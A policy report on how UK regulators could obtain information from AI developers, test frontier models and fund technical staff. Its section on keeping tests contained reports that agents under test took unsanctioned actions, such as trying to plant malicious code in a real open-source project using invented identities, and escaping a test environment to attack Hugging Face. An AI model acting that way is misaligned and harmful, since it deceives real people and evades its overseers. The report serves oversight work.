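DNA screening is an example of a measure that a regulator can assess without a good estimate of uplift. If mandatory screening cost £10 million a year and an engineered outbreak would cost £100 billion, screening would pay for itself by cutting the annual chance of an outbreak by 1 in 10,000. These figures are illustrative, and nobody can measure a change that small. But a regulator can ask biologists whether removing an easy source of DNA would plausibly reduce the chance by that much, which is simpler than asking how likely an attack is. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published a full cost-benefit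 study for the UK in December 2025. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* compares voluntary guidance, conditions on public funding and mandatory rules.

The United States makes DNA screening a condition of federal funding. A White House policy issued on 5 November 2026 requires anyone who receives federal money for life sciences to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers (NTI, *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*). Suppliers must verify their customers, screen all but the shortest orders with software that a federal agency has tested, and report orders that raise concern. Benchtop machines that print DNA inside a laboratory must refuse any job that the screening software has not authorised. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding and be barred from receiving more for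 up to five years.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027, but it does not cover buyers who use private money. A wealthy company or a person working at home could therefore avoid screening unless suppliers decide to screen everyone. NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to close the gap, and major American suppliers support a law for the whole market. The suppliers' motive is partly commercial, because those that screen must compete with others that avoid the expense.

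The UK could attach similar conditions to its research grants while ministers decide on a law. Acting alone would have limits, because a British buyer might order from a supplier abroad. American rules may help. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that foreign suppliers may adopt screening even without a treaty, to keep access to the American market.

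The HSE already has authority over many of the laboratories where someone planning misuse would need to work. Its inspectors can check containment and training, and they could ask who is able to use the equipment outside normal hours and whether the laboratory buys from suppliers that screen. They could not require it to use those suppliers while the guidance is voluntary. Automated laboratories that take instructions over the internet deserve particular attention because they may let a customer buy some of the practical skill that the beginners in the trial lacked. The government acknowledged in July that such laboratories bring new security risks. An inspector can ask how the operator checks its customers and reviews their experiments, and pass anything suspicious to the police.

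More government money is going into detection and treatment. In October the government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, much of it in credits for using their models. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the lab will start by working to detect outbreaks earlier and develop vaccines and treatments faster. It will be an independent research organisation, not a regulator, and its dependence on the two developers would give it a conflict of interest in assessing their models.

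If ministers make screening mandatory, they will also have to choose who enforces it. The HSE knows laboratories and the Home Office knows the listed pathogens, but checking a DNA supplier's software would be new work for both.

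## Legal powers to obtain information

Much of what UK regulators know about frontier models comes from what developers chose to publish or share with UK AISI. When Anthropic found that its biological filters had been off, it decided for itself how much to disclose. A regulator with a legal power to obtain information can choose what to ask, and a firm that does not answer breaks the law.

These powers usually let a regulator obtain only the information it needs for its own work, and only from the people and companies the statute covers. Bank supervisors, for example, can get almost anything from a bank, but much less from the company that built the bank's model.

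### Kinds of power

Banks rarely refuse a voluntary request for information, partly because their supervisors' rules already require them to be open and cooperative. An AI developer in California is not bound by those rules and may face no consequences for refusing a request from the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA).

An information notice is a written demand with a deadline. Part 11 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, *Information Gathering and Investigations* (2023), gives the financial regulators a version of this power. As the text stood in October 2023, the PRA or FCA could require an authorised firm, or another company in its group, to hand over specified information or documents within a reasonable time. If the firm fails to do so without a reasonable excuse, a court can punish it and its directors as if they were in contempt. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly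 gives a false answer can go to prison for up to two years.

Under section 100 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, Ofcom can require the recipient of a notice to "obtain or generate" information it does not already hold, which helps when a developer has never tested its model for a particular danger. Ofcom can fine a regulated online service up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

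Duties to report incidents help when the regulator does not yet know there is anything to ask about. An organisation normally has 72 hours to tell the Information Commissioner's Office about a breach of personal data that puts people at risk, and can be fined up to £8.7 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover if it does not. Employers must report deaths and serious injuries at work to the HSE. Banks must tell their supervisors anything the supervisors would reasonably expect to hear.

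If a criminal uses a chatbot to rob a bank, the bank has to report the theft. The chatbot's developer may have a record of the whole conversation, but it has no duty to tell the PRA.

A regulator that lacks the expertise to judge an answer can order a review by a "skilled person", an independent expert it chooses or approves. The expert reports to the regulator, usually at the firm's expense. The FCA could use this power to make the payments firm with the AI agent pay a specialist to repeat the 300 hostile messages properly. Anyone who supplies the firm with services related to the review must give the expert reasonable help, and the regulator can ask a court to enforce this.

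A regulator can use an interview to ask an engineer about what a written report left out. Ofcom can summon an online service's managers and current or former staff for interview, but only when it is investigating a possible breach. The Information Commissioner's Office is gaining similar powers. William Malcolm, one of its executive directors, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026) that the office would be able to compel witnesses for the first time, and to require technical reports.

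The HSE has the strongest powers of inspection. Under section 20 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, an inspector can enter a workplace without a warrant, have a dangerous machine dismantled or tested, and require anyone with relevant information to answer questions. It is a crime to refuse. Financial regulators normally need a warrant to search premises, and a police constable has to carry it out. But inspecting premises reveals less about software than about machinery. An inspector in a warehouse can see where the vehicles go, but the model that directs them probably runs in a data centre in another country.

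Some regulators can order a company to demonstrate its system. Ofcom can make a regulated service show its algorithms working in real time, or run a test while Ofcom's staff watch remotely, with at least seven days' notice. Ofcom might use this power to see what a platform recommends to children, according to Mondaq's *Ofcom issues final guidance on information gathering powers under Online Safety Act*. The competition authority has a similar power over the largest technology companies under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. But the company still operates the system, so the regulator has to know in advance which test would be informative.

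### Developers that the regulator does not license

The main UK regulators can all question such a developer in some circumstances, but for different purposes.

| Regulator | When it can question a developer it does not license | What refusal can cost |
|---|---|---|
| PRA and FCA | The developer supplies an insurer or certain investment firms, or supplies a bank with a service that could seriously threaten financial stability. | Punishment for contempt of court |
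| Ofcom | The developer appears to have information that Ofcom needs for its online safety work. | Civil penalties. The criminal offences apply only to providers of regulated services. |
| Information Commissioner's Office | The developer handles personal data, or knows about someone else's suspected breach. | A fine of up to £17.5 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover |
| Competition and Markets Authority | The developer has information relevant to a competition or consumer inquiry. | A fine of up to 1 per cent of worldwide turnover, and more for each day of delay |
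| HSE | The developer has information relevant to an inquiry into a British workplace. | Prosecution |

The financial regulators' powers over a developer depend, rather oddly, on whether its customers are insurers or banks. Under the October 2023 text, the PRA or FCA could send an ordinary notice to anyone who provided any service to an insurer. For a bank's supplier, the PRA had to rely on section 165A, which it could use only if it considered that the service, or its failure, posed or was likely to pose a serious threat to the stability of the UK financial system. Except in urgent cases, it also had to give its reasons and hear objections first. The PRA could therefore question a developer more easily about a model that drafted an insurer's letters than about one that approved a bank's payments.

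A regulator can also seek information from the developer by two less direct routes. A skilled person who reviews a bank's use of a model can ask the developer for help, and an investigator looking into the bank can require any person to produce relevant documents. But the regulator needs a good reason to open an investigation, which would be a heavy-handed way to collect background facts about a model. The developer may also have no contract with the bank, if the bank bought its product from a software company that rents the model. The developer's lawyers could then argue that it provides no service to the bank.

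The Information Commissioner's Office probably has the clearest authority over developers in general. Malcolm told the committee that its remit covers any processing of personal data, from the training of a model to the apps built on it. Ofcom's position is less certain. Andrew Breeze, one of its directors, told the same committee that AI chatbots and image generators included some new activities that did not fall squarely within its online safety remit.

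A developer's being based abroad limits a regulator's legal powers less than its ability to enforce them. The Court of Appeal has held that the competition authority could demand information from the German parent companies of BMW and Volkswagen during a cartel investigation. But disputes over jurisdiction can take years. In 2022 the Information Commissioner's Office fined Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company, about £7.5 million. A tribunal overturned the fine because it found that the regulator lacked jurisdiction, and a higher tribunal did not rule in the regulator's favour on that point until October 2025.

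OpenAI and Anthropic have offices in London and many British customers, so they would put that business at risk if they ignored a British court. A foreign developer that publishes an open-weight model may lose nothing by ignoring the court if it has no British staff, assets or contracts.

### Critical third parties

The strongest powers in financial regulation over an unlicensed supplier come from the regime for critical third parties in the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*. When judging whether a supplier's failure could threaten the stability of the financial system, or confidence in it, the Treasury must consider how important the supplier's services are, how many firms rely on them, and what kinds of firms these are.

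In July 2026 the Treasury designated Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as the first critical third parties. A major cloud outage in October 2025 had affected numerous financial firms (Morrison Foerster, *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*, 2026). In November 2026 the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, 2026). The nine include the cloud companies through which many banks rent AI models, but no company whose main business is building them.

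The Bank of England, PRA and FCA can send information notices to a designated supplier, order skilled-person reviews of it, investigate it, and direct it to do or stop doing something. They can also demand information from other companies in its group. Google DeepMind belongs to the same group as Google Cloud, so the regulators already have a route to one frontier developer. But they can use this route only for their work on critical third parties, which the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) limits to the resilience of the services supplied to UK financial firms. They could ask whether an update might interrupt the banks' fraud checks, but they would struggle to justify asking how much the same model would help a criminal attack the banks.

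The penalties are also weaker than they look. The regulators can publish criticism of the supplier, or restrict or ban its services to financial firms, but the chapter gives them no power to fine it. They can restrict or ban services only if this will not threaten financial stability. The Treasury designates suppliers because their failure could threaten that stability, so a sudden ban is least credible against the most important ones. The regulators could more plausibly forbid new contracts and leave existing ones in place.

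The Commons Treasury Committee has said that the government may need to consider designating specific AI firms, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026). Designation would take about six months, according to Linklaters' *UK lays out six month process to choose critical third parties*. The supplier gets three months to make its case, and the Treasury then has up to three more to decide. A developer might replace its main model in that time, but the designation would still hold because it applies to the company.

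The legal test is a harder obstacle because it depends on how much financial firms rely on the developer, not on how much the developer's model helps criminals.

### Ten questions about one model

Suppose six British banks rent the same model directly from an American developer and use it to screen payments for fraud. The Treasury has not designated the developer. The PRA wants to know how badly the banks would suffer if the model failed, and how much the model would help someone attack them. It might ask for these ten items.

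| Item | Who has it | Can the PRA compel it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The services in which each bank uses the model | Banks | Yes |
| 2. The contracts, including notice of changes and rights to audit | Banks | Yes |
| 3. The banks' own tests of their fraud systems | Banks | Yes |
| 4. Records of errors, outages and complaints | Banks | Yes |
| 5. Plans for working without the model | Banks | Yes |
| 6. A list of all the financial firms that use the model | Developer | In part, by asking each firm it supervises |
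| 7. The date and content of every change to the model | Developer | In part, if the developer told the banks |
| 8. The developer's tests of the model's hacking ability | Developer | Not with an ordinary notice |
| 9. Attempts to use the model against banks, and how often safeguards failed | Developer | Not with an ordinary notice |
| 10. Security breaches at the developer, including theft of the model | Developer | Not with an ordinary notice |

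The PRA can compel disclosure of the first five items and parts of the next two, which is enough to judge how much the banks depend on the model. The last three would be the most useful for assessing the threat from attackers.

The PRA could try section 165A. If all six banks would have to stop making payments whenever the model failed, the PRA could reasonably consider that a serious threat to stability. It could then ask for documents that the Bank of England reasonably needs for its work on financial stability, which might well include the results of hacking tests. The developer could reply that those results have nothing to do with screening payments. The outcome would depend on how directly the PRA could connect them to a threat to the financial system.

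Designation would be a more reliable way to get items 6, 7 and 10, because all three affect the service's resilience. It would help much less with items 8 and 9.

If an insurer also uses the model, the PRA might be able to send the developer an ordinary notice about the service the insurer receives. Many facts about the model are the same for every customer. But the PRA would need a genuine reason connected with the insurer, and a court might object if the PRA was really collecting evidence about banks.

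The banks can also obtain information by contract. The FCA says that financial firms remain responsible for checking their suppliers even after the Treasury designates those suppliers. The PRA could tell the six banks that it expects their contracts to include a right to the developer's change records and a summary of its security tests. A large bank might win such a clause, particularly if its rivals asked for the same one, but a small payments firm would probably have to accept the developer's standard terms.

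### The EU's requests to model providers

The European Commission can obtain information directly from AI companies, without going through a bank or an insurer. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI Agents* that the EU's AI Act applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the European market, wherever they are based. Under Article 91, the Commission can require such a company to hand over the technical documents that the Act obliges it to keep, and any further information needed to judge whether it is complying. The request must state the legal basis, the purpose and a deadline. The Commission sent its first requests in August 2026, the month its power to fine these companies took effect.

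Article 101 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for ignoring a request for information or supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. If the documents are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92.

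Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission could therefore ask for much of the information in items 8, 9 and 10, which the PRA would not get by sending banks an ordinary notice. The Commission also knows that certain documents should exist, because the law requires developers to write them.

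National market surveillance authorities, which check products already on sale, supervise most AI systems built on these models. For high-risk systems, they can demand documentation and training data and, as a last resort, source code. In finance, the authority is normally the existing financial supervisor. If an authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying model, it can ask the Commission's AI Office to obtain that information. The AI Office then has 30 days to supply what it considers relevant.

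UK regulators have no equivalent office. Even in the EU, it may take time to see whether the arrangement works, because lawmakers have delayed the main duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that AI agents complicate the division of responsibility between national authorities and the AI Office, and could delay intervention. Many agents are not high-risk systems under the Act, so a supervisor concerned about an agent may be unable to use this route.

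British regulators may eventually get access to information that the European Commission obtains under the EU AI Act. The Act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed suitable confidentiality agreements. But the Commission would decide what to request, and it would be checking compliance with EU law.

### How information powers fail

A regulator with ample legal powers can still ask for the wrong information. If the PRA asks a developer whether its model poses a cyber risk, it will probably get a general statement about the company's commitment to security. It would learn more by asking for all results from testing the version banks use on simulated network attacks, including the number of attempts, the limit on computing and whether safeguards were on. Whoever drafts the request has to know that these details change what a score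 means. UK AISI could help with the drafting without any legal power of its own.

The regulator may also be unable to check the answer. Criminal penalties discourage lies, but they do not help when a developer honestly reports a test that was too easy or stopped too soon. Regulators can partly protect themselves by asking the banks and the developer the same question separately and comparing the replies. They can also ask for the underlying records. Suppose a developer classifies 1,000 conversations as harmless and is wrong about 50 of them. A random sample of 60 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one mistake. The regulator can draw this sample without expert help, but it may need a biologist or a security specialist to recognise a dangerous conversation.

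Confidentiality is a smaller obstacle than firms sometimes suggest. A company can usually withhold its lawyers' advice, but it cannot refuse a valid notice simply because the answer contains trade secrets. A contract between a bank and a developer may forbid disclosure, but such contracts normally make an exception for disclosures the law requires. The regulator must then keep the information secure, since a file describing how to get round a model's safeguards could help a criminal.

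Passing information to another public body is harder than obtaining it. Under section 348 of the Financial Services and Markets Act, it can be a crime for a financial regulator to disclose confidential information without the consent of both whoever supplied it and whoever it concerns. Similar restrictions apply to Ofcom, the competition authority and the Information Commissioner's Office. All these restrictions have exceptions, known as gateways, which allow disclosure to certain bodies or for certain purposes.

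Suppose the Information Commissioner's Office is investigating a data breach at a developer and finds records of criminals planning attacks on banks. Its lawyers would have to find a legal gateway that permits the disclosure before it could tell the PRA. Breeze told the committee that Ofcom talks to the data protection regulator very regularly and shares an office with it, but neither can pass on a confidential file just because the other would find it useful. A gateway often exists between large regulators, so the usual problem is delay. It is less certain that one exists for UK AISI, because Parliament wrote most of these gateways before the institute existed and has given it no statutory functions.

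Parliament handled information sharing better in the regime for critical third parties. The Bank, PRA and FCA must coordinate their work on designated suppliers and seek information and advice from one another, unless the burden would be disproportionate. They have also signed a memorandum to support information sharing with overseas authorities, including those in the EU. Other regulators can make sharing easier without new legislation. When they first send a developer a notice, they can ask it to consent to their sharing the answer with UK AISI and any other regulator likely to need it.

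## Access to models for testing

A developer can answer an information notice only with what it knows or can find out, and its own tests may have been too easy. An outside tester can produce evidence that the developer doesn't have.

Outside testers also choose what to look for. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an older paper from the UK's testing institute, lists this as a benefit of independence. A developer about to launch a product has little reason to search for more dangers. In the institute's founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, UK ministers argued that only governments can run evaluations on national security, because these require very sensitive knowledge. For example, a tester has to know the correct answer to judge whether a model's advice on a nerve agent is correct.

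The PRA needs documents as well as tests, because testing cannot show how many criminals have already tried to use a model against banks or whether someone has stolen a copy of it. Test results also apply to only one version of a model, which the developer may replace the following week.

### Levels of access

What a tester can learn depends on how much of the model the developer opens up.

| Access | What a tester can find out | What could go wrong |
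|---|---|---|
| The public product | What an ordinary customer can get it to do | The company may change the product without notice, or block the tester's account for apparent misuse. |
| The programming interface, through which software sends prompts directly to the model | How the model behaves over thousands of repeated prompts | Someone could use the answers to train a copy, or steal the tester's login. |
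| A version with safeguards off | What the model could do for a person who had got round its protections | Anyone who gained access would get dangerous help without having to defeat the safeguards. |
| Internal reasoning and logs | How the model reached an answer, whether it cheated, and what real users have asked it | Trade secrets and users' personal data could leak. |
| The weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training | Whether further training brings out hidden abilities, and what happens inside the model as it works | A thief would have the whole model permanently. |

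A model's weights can leak once they are shared. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the complete model soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) describe this leak and several others in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. They wrote the paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, after workshops and consultations with 39 experts.

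Access to a model for testing can be divided into three levels. With "black-box" access, a tester sees only the model's inputs and outputs. "Grey-box" access also shows some of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it gave to each word, and may let the tester retrain it on new examples. "White-box" access covers everything, including the weights and the developer's own records.

They then rate how far each kind of access would help someone steal a model, tamper with it or misuse it, and find that none is free of risk. The ability to alter a model's internals gets the worst ratings, because an intruder could remove its safeguards or plant a hidden fault. The ability to read those internals rates high for theft and accidental leaks. Sending prompts is among the safest kinds of access overall, but it still rates high for finding ways round the safeguards.

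These ratings are expert opinion, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. Google funded the project, staff from AI companies took part, and the paper does not cover access by government regulators. A government tester may have security-cleared staff and secure buildings, but it may be a more attractive target for foreign spies than a small research group. A regulator could sensibly use the ratings as a checklist of what to protect.

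Testers have long complained that outside access is too limited. In 2024 Stephen Casper and co-authors argued that black-box access was not enough for a rigorous audit. Hurel and colleagues write that testers can try only a small share of the possible prompts, and that their assumptions affect which ones they try. Testers may also misread the cause of what they see. For example, if a hospital's AI system rates patients who mention anxiety as less urgent, an outside tester can show the pattern but may not be able to tell whether the cause is the word "anxiety" or something else these patients tend to write.

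That argument is strong for claims that a model cannot do something, because a tester who gets no dangerous answers may have written poor prompts. The argument matters less to a regulator that has found a fault in a product. The MHRA can require the maker to correct the urgency scores without knowing which part of the model produced them.

Developers can decide how much access to give testers separately from whether to keep a model's safeguards on. They can offer a version without safeguards through an ordinary programming interface, which lets testers learn what the model can do without seeing its weights. This is a good compromise for many questions about misuse. Testers also need time, and outside reviewers have had anything from no time before release to more than 20 working days.

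### Testing by agreement

UK AISI had tested more than 30 models by October 2025, some before release and some after, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament. Developers give the institute access by voluntary agreement. It tests a model's capabilities, tries to break its safeguards, and tells the developer about weaknesses in time to fix them. The developer still decides whether to release the model.

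Developers have been fairly generous under this arrangement. *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, Whittaker's note for the law firm Burges Salmon, describes Anthropic and OpenAI's work in 2025 with UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The two companies shared their models, documentation, non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

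A sector regulator may not know which models the institute has examined. When an MP asked in January 2026 about recent models from four companies, the government replied that it does not give a running commentary on models being tested (Parallel Parliament). If the institute has published no result for a model, it may have found nothing alarming, found something too sensitive to publish, or never had the model. The PRA would have to ask the institute which of these was the case.

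Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026 without giving UK AISI access. This was the first time it had left the institute out of its pre-release testing, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged the gap that month in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release and could still examine models that represented "industry-wide capability jumps", as quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

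Anthropic faced no penalty, because it had broken no rule. The institute also could not test the model as a customer, as it can when a developer sells a model to everyone. Anthropic had judged that this model, Mythos 5.1, fell short of its threshold for help with novel biological weapons. A British regulator that wanted to check this judgement at the time could turn to the company and its outside reviewers, but not to its own government's testers.

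A single refusal does not show that voluntary testing has failed. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament in July that the institute had early access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. But developers are most likely to refuse tests of unusually sensitive models, which are the ones a regulator would most want tested.

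### Access decided in Washington

A developer's own government may also stop it from cooperating. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, American officials cited national security and disagreed with the company over a possible way around the models' safeguards.

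Anthropic could not separate American users from foreign ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everybody. A member of the House of Lords said in a debate that the company had less than 90 minutes to comply, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications* (2026). The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) reports that the US government lifted the export controls on 1 July, but the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) describes them as only partially lifted. Legal commentators thought this was the first use of export controls against an AI service already in operation.

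UK AISI had examined both models before their release, so the government still had test results when the models became unavailable. However, the order made no exception for allied governments' testers, so nobody in Britain could repeat a test or try a new one while it was in force. Anthropic also tightened its safeguards to get the controls lifted, so any earlier test of those safeguards was out of date when the models became available again.

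Banks and hospitals would have lost a model just as suddenly. A supervisor abroad should therefore ask the firms it supervises how they would work without an American model. It should also ask its own testers to save their prompts, settings and full results while they have access. The saved results will remain available if access ends, but testers cannot use them to answer new questions.

The next interruption came in late September, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with UK AISI until American authorities had reviewed them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) names Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna as the companies' releases that week. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A senior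 American official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. But UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release that month, so either the policy was newer than the official suggested or it allowed British tests after the American review.

On 12 October Narayan announced that the institute would keep its early access after all and was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that he had lobbied for the change. The talks ran from a gathering of AI developers hosted by the King in Scotland to the United Nations in New York, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. Asked how long the access would last, Narayan said that anyone who relies on another country's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test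 latest AI models, minister says*).

The Surrey paper, which has not been peer reviewed, proposes that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. Such guarantees would have helped in September, when the obstacle was a request from the White House. They would help less if a future administration considered them a threat to its own security.

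Nobody can withdraw open-weight models, so testers can always run them if they have computers that no foreign company can switch off. These models trail the best closed ones by some months. The Oxford researchers estimate that Britain hosts about 4 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1 per cent. That 0.1 per cent may be enough for testing, because running a model takes far less computing than training one.

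### The EU's power to evaluate models

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act gives the European Commission's AI Office a legal right to test general-purpose models. The office can test a model when the documents it has obtained are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It can run the evaluation itself or appoint outside experts, and can demand access through the programming interface or other technical means, including the source code. A developer that refuses access risks the same fine as one that ignores a request for information.

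RUSI contrasts the EU's published legal basis with an American executive order of June 2026, under which developers can voluntarily give the US government early access to models above a classified threshold. A developer can read the EU conditions and challenge a decision that does not meet them.

The Commission sent its first requests for information in August 2026, but it is not clear whether it has yet evaluated a model under Article 92, so there is little evidence of how well its power to test works. RUSI reports that developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. A company that fears a fine may supply only what the law requires, whereas UK AISI, which cannot fine anyone, has sometimes received more.

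The EU also has a voluntary code of practice, whose signatories promise independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources". The access can include a model's internal components and versions without safeguards. Hurel and colleagues point out that nobody has settled what "sufficient" means, so a developer and a tester can both claim to be following the code while disagreeing about whether three days is long enough.

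Article 92 would not have solved the problem in June, because a Commission demand for access to Mythos 5 would have forced Anthropic to defy either the EU or the US government. Mythos 5.1 raises a different difficulty, because it is available only to American organisations and so may not count as being on the European market.

### What testing costs

The computing for a single test can be cheap. According to the University of Surrey, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre put the cost of one attempt on a simulated company network at around £65 in March 2026. Ten attempts would cost about £650 but leave a wide margin of error.

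A regulator that wants to measure a success rate of about 30 per cent to within ten percentage points would need about 80 attempts, which would cost £5,200 at £65 each. Testing on two networks, with safeguards on and then off, would bring this to £20,800. If the developer releases six significant versions in a year, testing them all would cost about £125,000. The £65 is a real figure and the rest are illustrative, but the total would be a small expense for the FCA.

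Testers cannot save much by skipping model versions. In May 2026 a newer version of Mythos Preview did better in UK AISI's tests than the one the institute had examined a month earlier. More computing can also improve a model's score. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the institute capped its shorter tasks at 2.5 million tokens but used up to 100 million in other experiments. Tokens are the fragments of text by which developers usually charge, so at the same price per token, an attempt that uses 100 million costs 40 times as much as one that uses 2.5 million. A regulator that pays only for the cheaper test may underestimate what a well-funded attacker could do.

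Computing is only part of the cost of testing. Someone has to build the simulated network and update it as models improve, and specialists have to study what the model did. Trials with people require far more resources. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues allowed for nearly 24,000 hours of participants' time, which is too much to repeat for every new version of a model.

Investigations can be expensive too. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research produced a 91-page report on the attack. Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas School of Law, said they worked unpaid and without all the relevant files, and used $400,000 of computing credits supplied by OpenAI. He warned of a "tokenocracy", in which only those who can afford computing can do the research that holds developers to account (Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’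 Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026)).

His warning applies more to charities and universities than to a large financial regulator, which could pay for routine tests out of its ordinary budget. But investigating hundreds of agents at once takes far more computing than a routine test. If the developer under investigation pays for that computing, it also decides how much checking the investigators can do. A public body that expects to investigate such incidents should have its own computing budget before one occurs.

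### Keeping tests contained

Testing a model for dangerous capabilities can itself cause harm. In late July 2026, UK AISI ran 122 cyber tests, and agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of them. According to eWeek, Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented identities to win over one of its maintainers. The attempt failed, and AISI found no resulting harm. In its summary, AISI describes "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during a routine evaluation.

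The testers had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure the most the models could do. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often an ordinary customer's agent would behave like this, but they show that expert testers can lose control of a test. Tests by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also reached outside systems over the summer.

A tester that wants to run capable agents without safeguards needs an environment with no route to the internet, copies of any websites the task requires, and passwords that don't work on real systems. Staff should watch the run and be able to stop it immediately. They should also attack the environment themselves beforehand, because OpenAI's agents escaped theirs through a previously unknown flaw.

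Isolating an agent in a sealed network makes the test less realistic, because testers cannot see how it would deceive a stranger online or use a tool it had found for itself. Testers can build a larger imitation of the internet, which costs more, or accept that they will miss some abilities. A sector regulator without experience of this kind of testing should not attempt it.

### Which tests a sector regulator should run

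Sector regulators are best placed to test finished products in the setting where people use them. To test the software that sorts patients by urgency, the MHRA could ask clinicians to write 400 descriptions of patients and agree how urgent each one is. It could then run all the descriptions through the software and count how many urgent patients are placed too low. Finally, it could change only the wording, by adding spelling mistakes or making the patient a woman instead of a man, and see whether the answers change.

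This test needs no access to the underlying model. At ten minutes per description, the clinicians would spend about 67 hours on the full set, and the computing would cost very little. The MHRA could run the same descriptions again whenever the developer changed the model. It should keep some of the descriptions secret, since a manufacturer that knew them all could adjust its product to pass. UK AISI could run the software just as well, but it would have to borrow the clinicians.

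The FCA could test the payments firm's agent in much the same way, using invented customers and a copy of the system with no connection to real money. The HSE could simulate a day when two vehicles have broken down and check whether the warehouse software's plan sends people across the vehicles' route. Some regulators can already order such tests. Ofcom, for example, can make a regulated service run a test while Ofcom staff watch. Others would need the firm's cooperation or a skilled person's review.

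Regulators should leave tests of hacking and weapons capabilities to UK AISI or a similar body, along with any test that requires a model without safeguards or access to its internal reasoning or weights. Every regulator can use the results, so they need not each run the tests. A developer would also be right to resist giving eight regulators a version of its model without safeguards, because each extra copy or login increases the chance of a leak.

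Some questions require knowledge of both AI models and the sector. UK AISI's simulated company had no defenders, but the Bank of England knows from its CBEST penetration tests how banks detect and respond to intruders. The Bank could describe a typical bank's defences without identifying any firm, and UK AISI could build a matching network and run the attack on it in isolation.

A regulator that uses the institute's results should ask how the institute ran the test and what the developer declined to provide. If the institute never had access to the model, a cautious supervisor would assume that the model is at least as capable as its predecessor. A bank loses little by making that assumption, because faster repairs and better recovery plans would also help against the older model.

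## Technical staff and budgets

A regulator that leaves the hardest tests to UK AISI still needs people who can understand the results. It also needs people to test products in its own sector, question firms and decide how to act on the answers. Few regulators can hire a team that covers all of this, so they have to decide which skills are essential.

### The work and who does it

Five kinds of people do this work, though in a small regulator one person may fill two of the roles.

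| Role | What this person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation reader | Looks for the flaw in someone else's test | Notices that 300 hostile messages from one contractor prove little |
| Evaluation runner | Builds a test, gets the model to do its best and keeps it contained | Attacks the payments firm's agent with messages that adapt to its replies |
| Subject specialist | Judges what a result would mean outside the test | Says whether a model's advice on growing a microbe would work |
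| Lawyer | Finds the power to ask, and any duty the firm has broken | Drafts a notice to a developer that a court would uphold |
| Inspector | Finds out what the firm does in practice | Checks how often warehouse staff overrule the software's plan |

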